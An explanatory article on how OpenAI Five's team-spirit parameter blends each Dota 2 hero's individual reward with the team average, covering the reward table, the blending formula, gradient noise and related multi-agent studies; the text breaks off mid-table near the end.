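# Graded reward sharing and the team-spirit parameter in OpenAI Five

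## OpenAI Five and how its heroes were trained

OpenAI Five is a computer program, built by the AI company OpenAI, that plays the video game Dota 2 as a full team of five. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. A separate copy of a neural network controlled each of the team's five characters, and the copies learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. OpenAI rewarded each character for both its own successes and the team's, and changed the mixture during training. A number between 0 and 1, which the developers named team spirit, set how much of each character's reward was its own and how much was the team average.

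*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the full technical account of OpenAI Five. Its appendices cover team spirit in a few paragraphs, but readers need some knowledge of the game and the training method to follow them.

### The game

Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and the game ends when one team destroys the Ancient, the central building of the other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own set of abilities. Each team also has a constant stream of weak, computer-controlled fighters called creeps, which walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Towers guard the way. Heroes collect gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. They use gold to buy items, and experience strengthens their abilities, so a hero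 that struggled to kill one creep in the opening minutes can often kill many with a single attack near the end.

Teammates' interests can conflict. The gold for a creep goes to the hero that lands the last blow, so two heroes near the same creep briefly compete for it, although a victory would reward them both. Human teams commonly deal with this by concentrating resources in their strongest heroes, and Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five came to do the same as it improved. A hero also sometimes has to die so that its team can destroy a tower or a teammate can escape.

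A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per hero in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. OpenAI simplified the game somewhat by limiting the system to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written scripts, instead of the network, to buy items and control the courier that delivers them.

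### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good results become more likely. The policy is a function that takes what the program has observed so far and returns a probability for each available action. In OpenAI Five, the policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable weights. At an average step, the program randomly chose one of 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, according to their probabilities.

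OpenAI wanted a policy that wins, but a win comes once in 20,000 decisions and gives very little information about any one of them. So the developers added rewards and penalties for smaller events. For example, a hero gained reward for gold and experience and lost reward when it died. They chose these at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

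Training aims to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of all future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In the post that introduced the system, OpenAI (2018) expressed γ as a half-life, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. The half-life is 46 seconds with γ = 0.998 and about five minutes with γ = 0.9997. With the shorter half-life, a reward ten minutes away adds almost nothing to the return, so training does very little to favour plans that take that long to produce a reward.

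Training judges each action by its advantage, which is the return expected after that action minus the value of the situation. The value function estimates this value, the return that the policy can expect from a given situation. The advantage therefore measures whether the action was better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. OpenAI Five estimated advantages by a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The method builds on a one-step estimate, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. Suppose the estimated value of a situation is 3.0, the hero kills a creep for a net reward of about 0.4, and the estimated value of the new situation is 3.1. The one-step estimate of the action's advantage is then about 0.5.

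An estimate from a single step is fairly steady, but any error in the value function carries over into it. An estimate from all the later rewards avoids that error but has high variance, meaning it differs widely from game to game, because many other events affect those rewards. The method blends estimates of every length, which keeps the variance down but introduces some error.

A policy-gradient method then uses the advantages to change the weights. For every action that the policy took, one can compute the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that action more probable in that situation. The method multiplies each direction by the advantage of the action and averages over a large batch of play:

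ĝ = average of Âₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the policy, θ its weights, aₜ the action at step t, sₜ the situation, and Âₜ the estimated advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

OpenAI Five was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to keep a policy from changing too much on the evidence of one batch. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the old one and removes the incentive for further change once the ratio is a set distance from 1, which was 0.2 for OpenAI Five. If the policy had given a successful action a probability of 10%, an update on that batch gained nothing by raising it above 12%. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this clipping as a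 low-compute approximation to a trust region, an explicit limit on how far one update may move the policy. In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

The policy started from random weights and learned through self-play, with every hero's teammates controlled by copies of the same network. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies that its current version no longer used. According to OpenAI's 2018 post, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games, but after several days they consistently followed basic human strategies. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

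### Five copies of one network

The five copies had identical weights, an arrangement called parameter sharing. Because a Dota 2 team shares its vision, each copy also received almost the same input, about 16,000 values describing the state of the game. Only a few values differed between copies, such as the terrain near the hero, the hero's own previous action and its distance from other units. An extra input marked which of the five heroes a copy was controlling, so the copies could choose different actions.

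Each hero's copy of the network used the same weights but also had a separate memory of the game so far. The core of the network was an LSTM, a type of network that carries an internal state from one step to the next, and each copy kept its own state throughout the game.

A "cross-hero pool" also connected the five copies. Before the input reached the LSTM, the network took the first quarter of each copy's processed vector, found the largest value at each position across the five, and gave the result to every copy. Berner and colleagues added the pool so that each copy could respond to inputs that only a teammate had received, but they did not test whether those inputs were needed. In 2018, OpenAI wrote that the heroes' networks in an earlier, smaller model had no explicit communication channel. The pool in the final model is arguably a narrow channel. It carried processed observations, perhaps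 including traces of what a teammate had just done, but not the contents of any hero's memory.

The five heroes are controlled by copies of one network, but identical weights do not by themselves give them a shared goal. In the training update, the advantages for each hero's actions come from that hero's own reward. If that reward depends only on the hero's own gains, training moves the shared weights towards a selfish policy, which benefits whichever hero it controls even when this harms a teammate. If each hero instead receives the team's average reward, the same update moves the weights towards a policy that benefits the team.

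Parameter sharing probably has a less direct effect. A habit that training strengthens in one hero can appear in all five, so if the policy learns to yield to teammates, those teammates will yield too. The credit assigned to a single action doesn't include this effect, but the effect changes the games used for later updates.

### Results and rating

OpenAI Five was trained in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, about 180 days of which were spent training. During the run, the developers changed the network and moved to new versions of the game, carrying over the learned weights each time. In August 2018 the system lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship. Eight months later it beat OG at a live event in San Francisco, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Landi (2019), in *AI beats e-sports world champions for the first time*, noted that the system had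 lost its previous public match against human players.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It faced 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing to 29 teams. Abandoned games raise the win rate slightly, because OpenAI counted a game as won when the human team abandoned it. These games account for 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

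Matches against people were too infrequent to track progress from day to day, so OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft Research developed for matching players in online games. TrueSkill estimates a player's skill from wins and losses against other rated players. On OpenAI's scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of zero. A hand-written script that could beat beginners scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. A gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins roughly 80% of the time. To rate a new version, OpenAI had it play 750 games against opponents of similar strength from a pool of 83 reference agents.

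The ratings are biased against early versions, because every version had to play under the final rules of the game, which the early ones had not trained under. A more basic limitation for studying teamwork is that TrueSkill ratings are based only on who won. Two teams could have the same rating even if one relied on five strong individual performances and the other on sacrifice and good timing.

### Individual and shared reward

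Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action caused a reward. For a single agent, this is hard mostly because rewards are delayed. A purchase or a retreat may decide a fight several minutes later, after thousands of other actions. For a team, it is also hard to tell whose action caused the reward. When a tower falls, two heroes may have done the damage while a third held off the enemy elsewhere and a fourth did nothing useful, and the reward for the tower does not distinguish between them.

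Individual reward makes it easier to tell which hero's actions earned a reward, because the hero that kills a creep receives the reward and the others do not. But a hero then gains little by leaving gold to a teammate who could use it better, and it loses by dying so that a teammate can live. Shared reward gives every hero the same amount regardless of what it did, so a hero benefits from a sacrifice whenever the team as a whole comes out ahead. This makes each hero's contribution harder to identify, because a hero idling in a corner receives as much as the one that won the fight. Reward in OpenAI Five was never purely individual, since some rewards, including the one for winning, went to all five heroes from the start.

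People who played against or alongside OpenAI Five tended to describe it in terms of shared purpose. The commentator Blitz, who had played against an early version, told OpenAI in 2018 that it felt like "five selfless players". Sheever, another commentator, played with copies of the network as her teammates in 2019 and said that "my Viper gave his life for me", Viper being one of the heroes. A policy that had merely learned which sacrifices increase reward might leave the same impression. During training, OpenAI gradually raised the weight on the team's average reward, rather than switching the heroes from selfish to selfless at a single moment. In ordinary speech, however, a team either has a goal or lacks one. Is there a point in this gradual shift at which the team comes to have a goal?

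## How the team-spirit parameter divides reward

As the team-spirit parameter τ rises from 0 to 1, each hero's reward shifts smoothly from its own earnings to the team's average, though the shift is less even than the scale suggests.

OpenAI calculated the reward in four steps. It rewarded heroes for events in the game, subtracted the other team's average reward, scaled the result according to how long the game had lasted, and blended the rewards of the five heroes.

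### Solo and team rewards

Berner and colleagues list 21 kinds of event that bring a reward or a penalty. Ten are solo rewards, which go to a single hero, and eleven are team rewards, which go in full to all five heroes. The table gives the main ones. First-tier towers are the farthest from the base, and barracks are buildings inside it.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
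| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 for a full bar | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, besides the gold and experience | One hero |
| Landing the last blow on a creep | −0.16, besides the gold and experience | One hero |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Each of the five |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Each of the five |
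| Destroying a second-tier tower | 3 | Each of the five |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Each of the five |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Each of the five |
| Winning | 5 | Each of the five |

Kills and last hits carry penalties that offset part of the reward for the gold and experience they bring, so the net reward for last-hitting a creep is about 0.4.

Health counts for more when a hero has little of it. OpenAI gave a hero with a fraction x of its full health a score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, and multiplied changes in this score by 2. A hero loses about 0.56 points with the first half of its health and about 1.44 with the second half. Dying takes away 1 more point, so a hero that goes from full health to death loses 3 points in total.

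Two-thirds of the reward for a building comes as it loses health and the rest when it falls, so a first-tier tower brings each hero 1.5 points during the attack and 0.75 at the end. All five heroes receive the full 2.25 points, so the tower adds 11.25 to the team's total, compared with 2.25 for a solo reward of the same size.

### The other team and the clock

OpenAI next subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. It explained in 2018 that this was to prevent the heroes from finding positive-sum situations, in which both teams gain. Without the subtraction, two teams that kept to their own sides of the map and killed creeps would both collect plenty of reward. Subtracting the enemy average makes the ten heroes' rewards sum to zero, so two equally productive teams each average zero. It also gives a team a reason to defend, since a tower that adds 2.25 to each attacker's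 reward subtracts the same amount from each defender's.

Subtracting the enemy team's average reward also shares some reward among teammates. When a hero goes from full health to death, it loses 3 points and its team's average falls by 0.6. Each of the five opposing heroes therefore gains an extra 0.6, whichever of them made the kill.

The third step corrects for the heroes' growing strength, which makes the late game produce far more reward than the early game. Without a correction, training would concentrate on the late game. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.22 after 30 and about 0.10 after 45. In the table, destroying a barracks is worth more than winning, but the factor reverses this within the first four minutes, long before a team is likely to destroy a barracks.

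The factor is the same for all heroes at any given moment, so it doesn't change how one hero's gain compares with another's, but it shrinks solo rewards relative to the reward for winning. Winning is worth about as much as killing 12 creeps at the start of a game and about 125 after 45 minutes, although heroes also kill creeps much faster by then.

### The blend

The last step uses team spirit. If ρᵢ is a hero's individual reward, including its copy of any team reward, and ρ̄ is the average over the team, the hero's final reward is

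rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero kills a creep for 0.4 points while its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.08. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.304, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024. At τ = 0.8, the hero receives 0.144 and each teammate receives 0.064. At τ = 1, all five heroes receive 0.08.

The total is 0.4 in every case. Blending never changes the team's average, because averaging the formula over all five heroes gives (1 − τ)ρ̄ + τρ̄, which is ρ̄ again. It changes only how far each hero is from that average:

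rᵢ − ρ̄ = (1 − τ)(ρᵢ − ρ̄)

At τ = 0.8, for example, a hero that earned 1 point more than the average ends up only 0.2 above it.

Blending rewards and subtracting the enemy team's average reward, ē, can happen in either order. Subtracting first and then blending gives (1 − τ)(ρᵢ − ē) + τ(ρ̄ − ē), which simplifies to rᵢ − ē. Blending first and then subtracting gives the same result, because blending the enemy team's rewards doesn't change ē. The subtraction therefore takes the same amount from every hero on a team and doesn't affect how the team divides its reward.

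The blend does not change team rewards. If all five heroes earn 2.25 for a tower, the average is also 2.25, so each hero keeps 2.25 at any τ. A solo reward spreads across the team as τ rises. At τ = 1, a solo reward of 1 gives each hero 0.2, while a team reward of 1 gives each hero 1. Berner and colleagues note that team rewards then amount to five times as much in total as solo rewards of the same size. The team's total has this ratio at every τ, but each hero's own reward has it only at τ = 1.

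τ would have no effect without solo rewards, because every hero's individual reward would equal the team average. This was the case in a small training run in which OpenAI rewarded heroes only for winning or losing. The run reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the hand-written script, though it needed far more play than a run with the full list of rewards.

The formula can also be pictured as a common fund. Each hero contributes a fraction τ of its reward, and the total is divided equally among the heroes. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study similar arrangements among self-interested agents, who commit in advance to give each other fixed proportions of their future rewards. They contrast these transfers with reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra reward for behaving well, and object that the source of the extra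 reward is often unclear. OpenAI's blend is a transfer in this sense, since it moves reward between heroes and creates none. But OpenAI imposed the transfer, so it did not need terms that the heroes would accept.

The difference between blending in the team average and adding it to a hero's full reward matters less in training than in a contract. Suppose a designer keeps the hero's own reward whole and adds α times the team average, giving ρᵢ + αρ̄. This equals the blend with τ = α/(1 + α), multiplied by 1 + α. OpenAI divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which would largely cancel a constant multiplier like this one. However, no finite α corresponds to τ = 1, so adding the team average can make a hero's reward close to fully shared, but never completely so.

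### How much a teammate's reward counts

The average ρ̄ includes the hero's own reward, so τ is not the weight on teammates. For a team of n heroes, writing out the average gives these weights:

- on the hero's own individual reward: 1 − τ + τ/n
- on each teammate's individual reward: τ/n

Dividing the second by the first gives the relative regard for a teammate:

relative regard = τ / (n − (n − 1)τ)

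For five heroes, the relative regard is τ/(5 − 4τ). A relative regard of 0.1 means that one point for a teammate adds as much to a hero's final reward as a tenth of a point of its own. The last column of the table gives the reciprocal, which is how much one teammate has to gain to make up for a hero's loss of 1 point.

| τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward | Relative regard | Teammate's gain that offsets a loss of 1 |
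|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

At τ = 0.5, the midpoint of the parameter's range, a teammate's reward counts only a sixth as much as the hero's own. This ratio reaches one half only at a τ of about 0.83. It increases more between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1 than between 0 and 0.8, and its curve is 25 times as steep at τ = 1 as at τ = 0. If a developer raises τ at a steady rate, the ratio therefore stays low for most of the time and climbs steeply near the end.

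Because relative regard is a ratio, equal increases in τ change it by unequal amounts. Each increase of 0.1 in τ lowers the weight on a hero's own reward by 0.08 and raises the weight on each teammate's by 0.02. The loss of 0.08 makes little difference when the hero's own weight is near 1, but removes more than a quarter of that weight when it is near 0.3.

Another measure, the combined weight on all four teammates, is 0.8τ, so it rises linearly with τ. It overtakes the weight on the hero's own reward at τ = 0.625. This measure suits decisions that affect all four teammates alike, whereas relative regard suits a choice between one hero and another, such as which of two heroes should take a creep. The gold earns the same reward for either hero, so a hero that leaves the creep to a teammate receives less immediate reward when τ is below 1 and the same amount when τ is 1. Any benefit has to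 come later, for instance if the teammate's purchases help to win a fight.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, describe the same family of blends with a parameter s, which they call self-interest. It is the proportion of its own reward that an agent keeps, with the rest divided equally among the other agents. In the notation used here, s = 1 − τ + τ/n. A completely self-interested agent has s = 1. When the whole team shares rewards equally, s is 1/n rather than 0, because each agent still keeps 1/n of its own reward.

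They also chose their test values by ratio, using nine settings from 20:1 to 1:1, where the first number is the weight on an agent's own reward and the second is the weight on another agent's. They reason that an agent typically has to choose between taking a benefit and letting another agent have it, which is the choice that relative regard describes. In a team of five, these settings would correspond to τ values of about 0.21, 0.36, 0.56, 0.71, 0.77, 0.83, 0.88, 0.94 and 1, six of which are above 0.7. If the values of τ were evenly spaced instead, most of them would fall in the range where regard for teammates hardly changes.

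Relative regard also falls as the team grows. At τ = 0.3, it is 0.18 in a team of two, 0.13 in a team of three, 0.08 in a team of five and 0.06 in a team of seven. *Lucy-SKG* (2023) describes a program that plays Rocket League, a football game with cars, and divides rewards among its players using a team-spirit factor similar to OpenAI Five's. Rocket League teams are smaller than Dota 2 teams, so the same τ gives each teammate's reward more weight. Comparisons between such systems should use relative regard, or at least adjust for team size.

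### What heroes share at zero

Berner and colleagues describe τ = 0 as "every hero for themselves". This is accurate for the rewards that τ blends, but all five heroes still receive the team rewards in full, such as those for towers, barracks and victory. The enemy subtraction also gives all five the same benefit from any damage to an enemy hero.

So a team trained at τ = 0 could still learn to cooperate. If five heroes each gain 2.25 from a tower, they all have a reason to attack it, even though none of them gives any weight to a teammate's reward. Relative regard doesn't capture this shared interest, because it measures only that weight.

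A hero's interests coincide with its team's only up to a point. Each hero gets the full 2.25 for a tower whether or not it joins the attack, so if four teammates can take the tower without it, the hero earns more by staying away and killing creeps. At τ = 1, it gets a fifth as much reward for the creeps as at τ = 0, but the same reward for the tower. Raising τ therefore reduces the hero's private gain from staying away, though it doesn't eliminate the incentive, and makes the hero share the penalty when its absence gets a teammate killed.

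### A death in exchange for a tower

Suppose a hero at full health can help its team take a first-tier tower by drawing the enemy's attacks and dying. The hero loses 3 points of solo reward for dying. Each hero on the team, including the one that died, receives 2.25 points for the tower.

The hero's individual reward is −3 + 2.25 = −0.75, and each teammate's is 2.25. The team average is (−0.75 + 4 × 2.25)/5 = 1.65. The blended reward of the hero that died is therefore

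r = (1 − τ)(−0.75) + 1.65τ = −0.75 + 2.4τ

The hero's net change in reward from the sacrifice is zero at τ = 0.3125, negative below that value and positive above it. The hero loses 0.27 at τ = 0.2 and 0.03 at τ = 0.3, but gains 0.45 at τ = 0.5 and 1.65 at τ = 1. The team as a whole gains 8.25 points in every case.

The hero receives 2.25 for the tower at every value of τ, but its share of the 3-point penalty for its own death falls as τ rises. At τ = 0.3125, the weight on its own reward is 0.75, so it takes 2.25 points of the penalty and its teammates split the other 0.75. Each teammate's reward therefore falls from 2.25 at τ = 0 to 1.65 at τ = 1.

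The more valuable the building, the less sharing is needed to make dying for it worthwhile. A second-tier tower gives each hero 3 points, which offsets the penalty for dying even at τ = 0, and a third-tier tower or a barracks leaves the hero with a clear net gain. When reward is fully shared, dying is worthwhile for anything that gives each team member more than 0.6 points.

Rescuing a teammate is a harder case because the benefit goes to one hero instead of all five. If a hero gives up 3 points to save a teammate from losing 3, it breaks even only at τ = 1. Saving two such teammates breaks even at about τ = 0.83, and saving all four at τ = 0.625. The rescuer gains when relative regard multiplied by the teammates' total benefit exceeds the points it loses. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. A hero's willingness to die for a tower is thus weak evidence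 of how much weight its reward puts on its teammates. Willingness to die for one teammate would be stronger evidence, provided the rescue brought no other reward.

The figure of 0.3125 depends on three simplifications, one of which is that it leaves out what the enemy gains from the kill. The enemy team's average reward is subtracted from each hero's reward, so each point the enemy team earns lowers the dying hero's reward by 0.2 and raises the break-even τ by about 0.08. If the kill earned the enemy 1.5 points, the dying hero would gain from the sacrifice only above τ = 0.44.

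It also leaves out the health that the hero regains. Dead heroes return after a delay with their health restored, and if that counts as health gained, they recover the 2 points they lost. Berner and colleagues say they modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, which scores each situation and rewards changes in the score, so that a loss and a later recovery cancel out. They add that the method's guarantees do not hold for their system. With rewards discounted at a half-life of 46 seconds, a hero that returned after 46 seconds would recover the equivalent of 1 point, for a net loss of 2 from its death. The tower would then make the sacrifice worthwhile even at τ = 0.

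The last simplification, and probably the largest, is to ignore how the death and the loss of the tower affect rewards later in the game. A dead hero earns no gold or experience until it comes back, and its team may lose the next fight without it. Losing the tower leaves the enemy buildings behind it less protected, and destroying those buildings earns each hero a larger reward than the first tower did.

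## Why training began with mostly individual reward

Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately care about τ = 1, where heroes share reward fully, because a hero's actions should serve the success of the whole team. They nevertheless began training with a low τ because, they write, low team spirit "reduces gradient variance in early training". Each hero therefore gets a clearer signal while it learns to fight.

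Gradient variance is how much the computed change to the weights differs between batches of games played with the same policy. If it is high, much of each update is due to chance, and the policy needs more games to make the same progress. The rewards for gold, health and deaths were meant to reduce this variance, since they arrive soon after the actions that cause them. Sharing them across a team may increase it instead, because a hero rewarded for a teammate's good action learns nothing about its own, and its reward becomes harder to predict.

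### How a teammate's reward enters the update

With five copies of one network, the policy-gradient update described earlier adds up the contributions of all five heroes' actions:

ĝ = average of Σᵢ Âᵢ ∇θ log πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action of hero i, sᵢ is the situation as its copy of the network sees it, and Âᵢ is the advantage estimated from that hero's blended reward. The blended reward puts a weight of 1 − 0.8τ on the hero's own individual reward and 0.2τ on each teammate's. The advantage splits in the same proportions, provided the value function does too. Let Aᵢⱼ stand for the advantage of hero i's action measured in hero j's individual reward, or in other words how much the action improves hero j's prospects. The update becomes

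ĝ = average of [ (1 − 0.8τ) Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ ∇θ log πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ) + 0.2τ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aᵢⱼ ∇θ log πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ]

In five of these terms, a hero's own reward reinforces its action. The other twenty are cross terms, in which one hero's reward reinforces another hero's action. The cross terms are proportional to τ, so they are zero when τ = 0.

Suppose hero 3 casts a spell that heals hero 1. Hero 1 gains 0.5 points for the restored health. The spell uses a tenth of hero 3's mana, the energy that powers abilities, for which OpenAI's list of rewards deducts 0.075 points. At τ = 0, hero 3 loses the full 0.075, so the immediate reward trains the network not to heal. At τ = 0.5, hero 3's share of hero 1's reward is 0.05 and its own penalty shrinks to 0.045, so it gains only 0.005 by healing. At τ = 1, it gains 0.085.

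Parameter sharing does not supply the missing cross terms. The update still weights hero 3's action by hero 3's own advantage, so at τ = 0 the network learns from all five heroes that healing others wastes mana. A full derivative of one hero's return with respect to the shared weights would include the cross terms, which capture how teammates' actions affect that hero's reward. The standard update omits them because it treats each hero as a separate learner and its teammates as part of the environment.

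The update can also be written as (1 − τ) times the five own-reward terms plus τ times the gradient of the team's average reward. At τ = 1, training moves the weights in the direction that most increases the team's average. Below 1, it favours what each hero gains for itself, which is a systematic error if the aim is a good team. OpenAI accepted this error early in training to reduce noise. The advantage estimator described earlier involves a similar trade-off, because it relies partly on an imperfect value function to reduce variance.

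This tradeoff applies only to solo rewards. When a tower falls, all five heroes receive the full 2.25 points at every value of τ. Those points reinforce whatever each hero was doing at the time, even if it was wandering on the other side of the map, and a low τ does not reduce this noise.

### A simple model of the noise

Most of what a hero does has no effect on most of its teammates. If hero 3 kills a creep in one corner of the map while hero 1 dies in another, the true value of the cross term between them is zero, but the estimate from a single game is not, because it includes hero 1's death. Such coincidences cancel out over many games, but the more weight they have, the more games this takes.

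A small model with made-up numbers gives an idea of how many. Suppose that, over some stretch of play, each hero's individual reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, independently of its teammates' rewards. One action raises a hero's own reward by 0.1 on average and doesn't affect anyone else's. Let w be the weight on the hero's own reward and v the weight on each teammate's. The action then raises the hero's blended reward by 0.1w on average, while the random variation in that reward has a variance of w² + 4v².

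One might require an average gain at least two standard errors above zero to be fairly sure that the action helps. That takes 400 × (w² + 4v²)/w² samples. The fraction equals 1 + 4(v/w)², where v/w is the relative regard, so it stays close to 1 while relative regard is low and then grows quickly.

| τ | (w² + 4v²)/w² | Samples to detect a gain of 0.1 for the hero itself | Samples to detect a gain of 0.1 for one teammate |
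|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 400 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 410 | About 66,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 444 | 16,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 716 | 3,625 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last column shows the advantage of sharing for an action that raises one teammate's reward by 0.1 and leaves the hero's own unchanged. With no sharing, training can't detect this benefit. At τ = 0.3, detecting it takes about 160 times as many samples as detecting an equal benefit to the hero itself. At τ = 1, both take the same number of samples.

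For some actions, learning is even quickest with full sharing. Suppose an action lowers the hero's reward by 0.1 and raises each of its four teammates' rewards by 0.1, for a net team gain of 0.3. At τ = 0, about 400 samples are enough to establish that the action is bad for the hero, so training discourages it. At τ = 1, about 220 are enough to establish that it is good for the team. More data would not correct the mistake at τ = 0, because the estimate is accurate but the reward leaves out the teammates.

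Sharing probably slows learning more in a real game than in the model. Teammates' rewards often move together, as when several heroes die in a lost fight. If all five rewards rose and fell in step but the action still affected only one hero, sharing would multiply the samples needed by 1/w², which is already 1.7 at τ = 0.3 and reaches 25 at τ = 1. Subtracting the enemy team's average also adds noise that τ doesn't reduce. If the enemy heroes' rewards vary in the same independent way, learning about a hero's own gain takes about eight times as many samples at τ = 1 as at τ = 0, instead of five. On the other hand, heroes that compete for the same creeps gain at each other's expense, which makes the team's average steadier than in the model.

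All this applies throughout training but should matter most at the start, partly because a beginner has more to learn about its own play. A hero that walks aimlessly around the map can improve a great deal by hitting creeps and avoiding towers, and its own reward reflects both. It can hardly learn to support a teammate that is also wandering. The value function probably matters as well. The advantage subtracts what the value function predicts, so a teammate's reward adds noise only where the prediction is wrong. An untrained value function predicts almost nothing correctly, including teammates' gold and deaths. As its predictions improve, a teammate's reward should add less noise.

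The noise grows with team size, and at τ = 1 the factor in the model equals the number of agents. Biorobotics Lab's *Reward Decoupling for Multi-Agent RL* (2023) argues more generally that each agent's contribution becomes harder to judge as more agents learn together, and gives this as one reason large multi-agent systems need so much computation. Parameter sharing partly offsets the added noise. Five copies of one network collect five times as much experience per game as a single hero, so under the model's assumptions a team that fully shares its reward needs about as many games as one hero learning alone from its own reward.

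### OpenAI's test of different settings

Berner and colleagues tested the idea by training with different values of team spirit (τ) and comparing how quickly each run reached a given TrueSkill rating. Below a rating of about 125, the run with τ = 0 was fastest. Runs with τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook it, and τ = 0.5 was the fastest to reach both 150 and 175.

These ratings all come from early in training and are far below the 254 of the version that beat the world champions. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that τ = 1 would be best later on, because it rewards what they actually wanted, but the experiment didn't run long enough to test this.

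The experiment was also small. It probably used the same reduced set-up as the paper's other comparisons, with batches an eighth the size of those in Rerun, OpenAI's second full training run, in 2019. Four identical runs in that set-up differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, and OpenAI could not repeat every experiment, so a brief lead for τ = 0 over τ = 0.3 could be partly luck. Under the simple noise model, there should be almost no difference between the two settings, but under the version with correlated rewards there should be a clear one. Noise also does more harm when batches are small, so a low τ may have helped less in the full run, where each update averaged over far more play.

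Another OpenAI experiment makes it less likely that noise is the whole explanation. Increasing the batch size sped up training to a rating of 175 more than training to a rating of 100. Larger batches help mainly by averaging out noise, so noise seems to have slowed training more at the later stage. If noise alone determined the best value of τ, that value should have fallen as the heroes improved. It rose instead, which suggests that the benefit of learning to help teammates grew faster than the harm from the extra noise.

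The comparison between fixed settings does not show whether gradually raising τ is better than holding it at a constant value such as 0.5. A rising schedule could combine the fast start with the better later progress. But heroes that have trained for weeks on mostly individual reward might have to unlearn selfish habits.

### Gradual sharing in other tasks

Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) borrowed the team-spirit parameter from OpenAI Five and tested a rising schedule directly. They used *Megaverse*, their fast simulator of three-dimensional worlds in which agents explore mazes, collect objects or build things out of boxes. The researchers trained teams of two and four agents with PPO on eight tasks, both with purely individual reward and with a team spirit that rose from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps.

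Sharing rewards helped on only one task, in which agents stack boxes and earn more the higher they place them. With individual reward, two agents did about as well as one, and four did consistently worse, because they competed for the reward of placing a box instead of building together. Sharing improved results for both team sizes. On the other seven tasks, it made no difference or hurt performance, which Petrenko and colleagues attributed to harder credit assignment.

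In one task where sharing did harm, agents search a maze for an object, and in another they gather objects spread over a landscape. Larger teams did better at both, but the agents could score well while ignoring each other, so the cross terms added noise and little useful signal. The tasks where sharing made no difference are less informative, because on several of them the agents hardly learned anything under either reward. Each result also rests on only three runs. Because the study didn't try a constant team spirit, it shows whether sharing helps on a task, but not whether introducing it slowly helps.

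Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) did include a constant mixture in their comparison. In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, they trained routers in a computer network to divide traffic among several paths so that no link carried too much. The global reward, which was the same for every router, was 1 minus the load on the busiest link in the network. The local reward was calculated the same way, but only from the links attached to the router or from all the links its traffic could reach. They also tried adding the two rewards with equal weight, and adding them with a weight on the local reward that shrank during training. Shrinking the local weight closely resembles raising team spirit, since the routers all end up with the same reward.

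They ran each version ten times on each of three networks and counted the runs that settled on a stable policy. Adding up their figures for the three networks and both kinds of local reward gives the following totals:

| Reward | Runs that converged |
|---|---|
| Global only | 7 of 30 |
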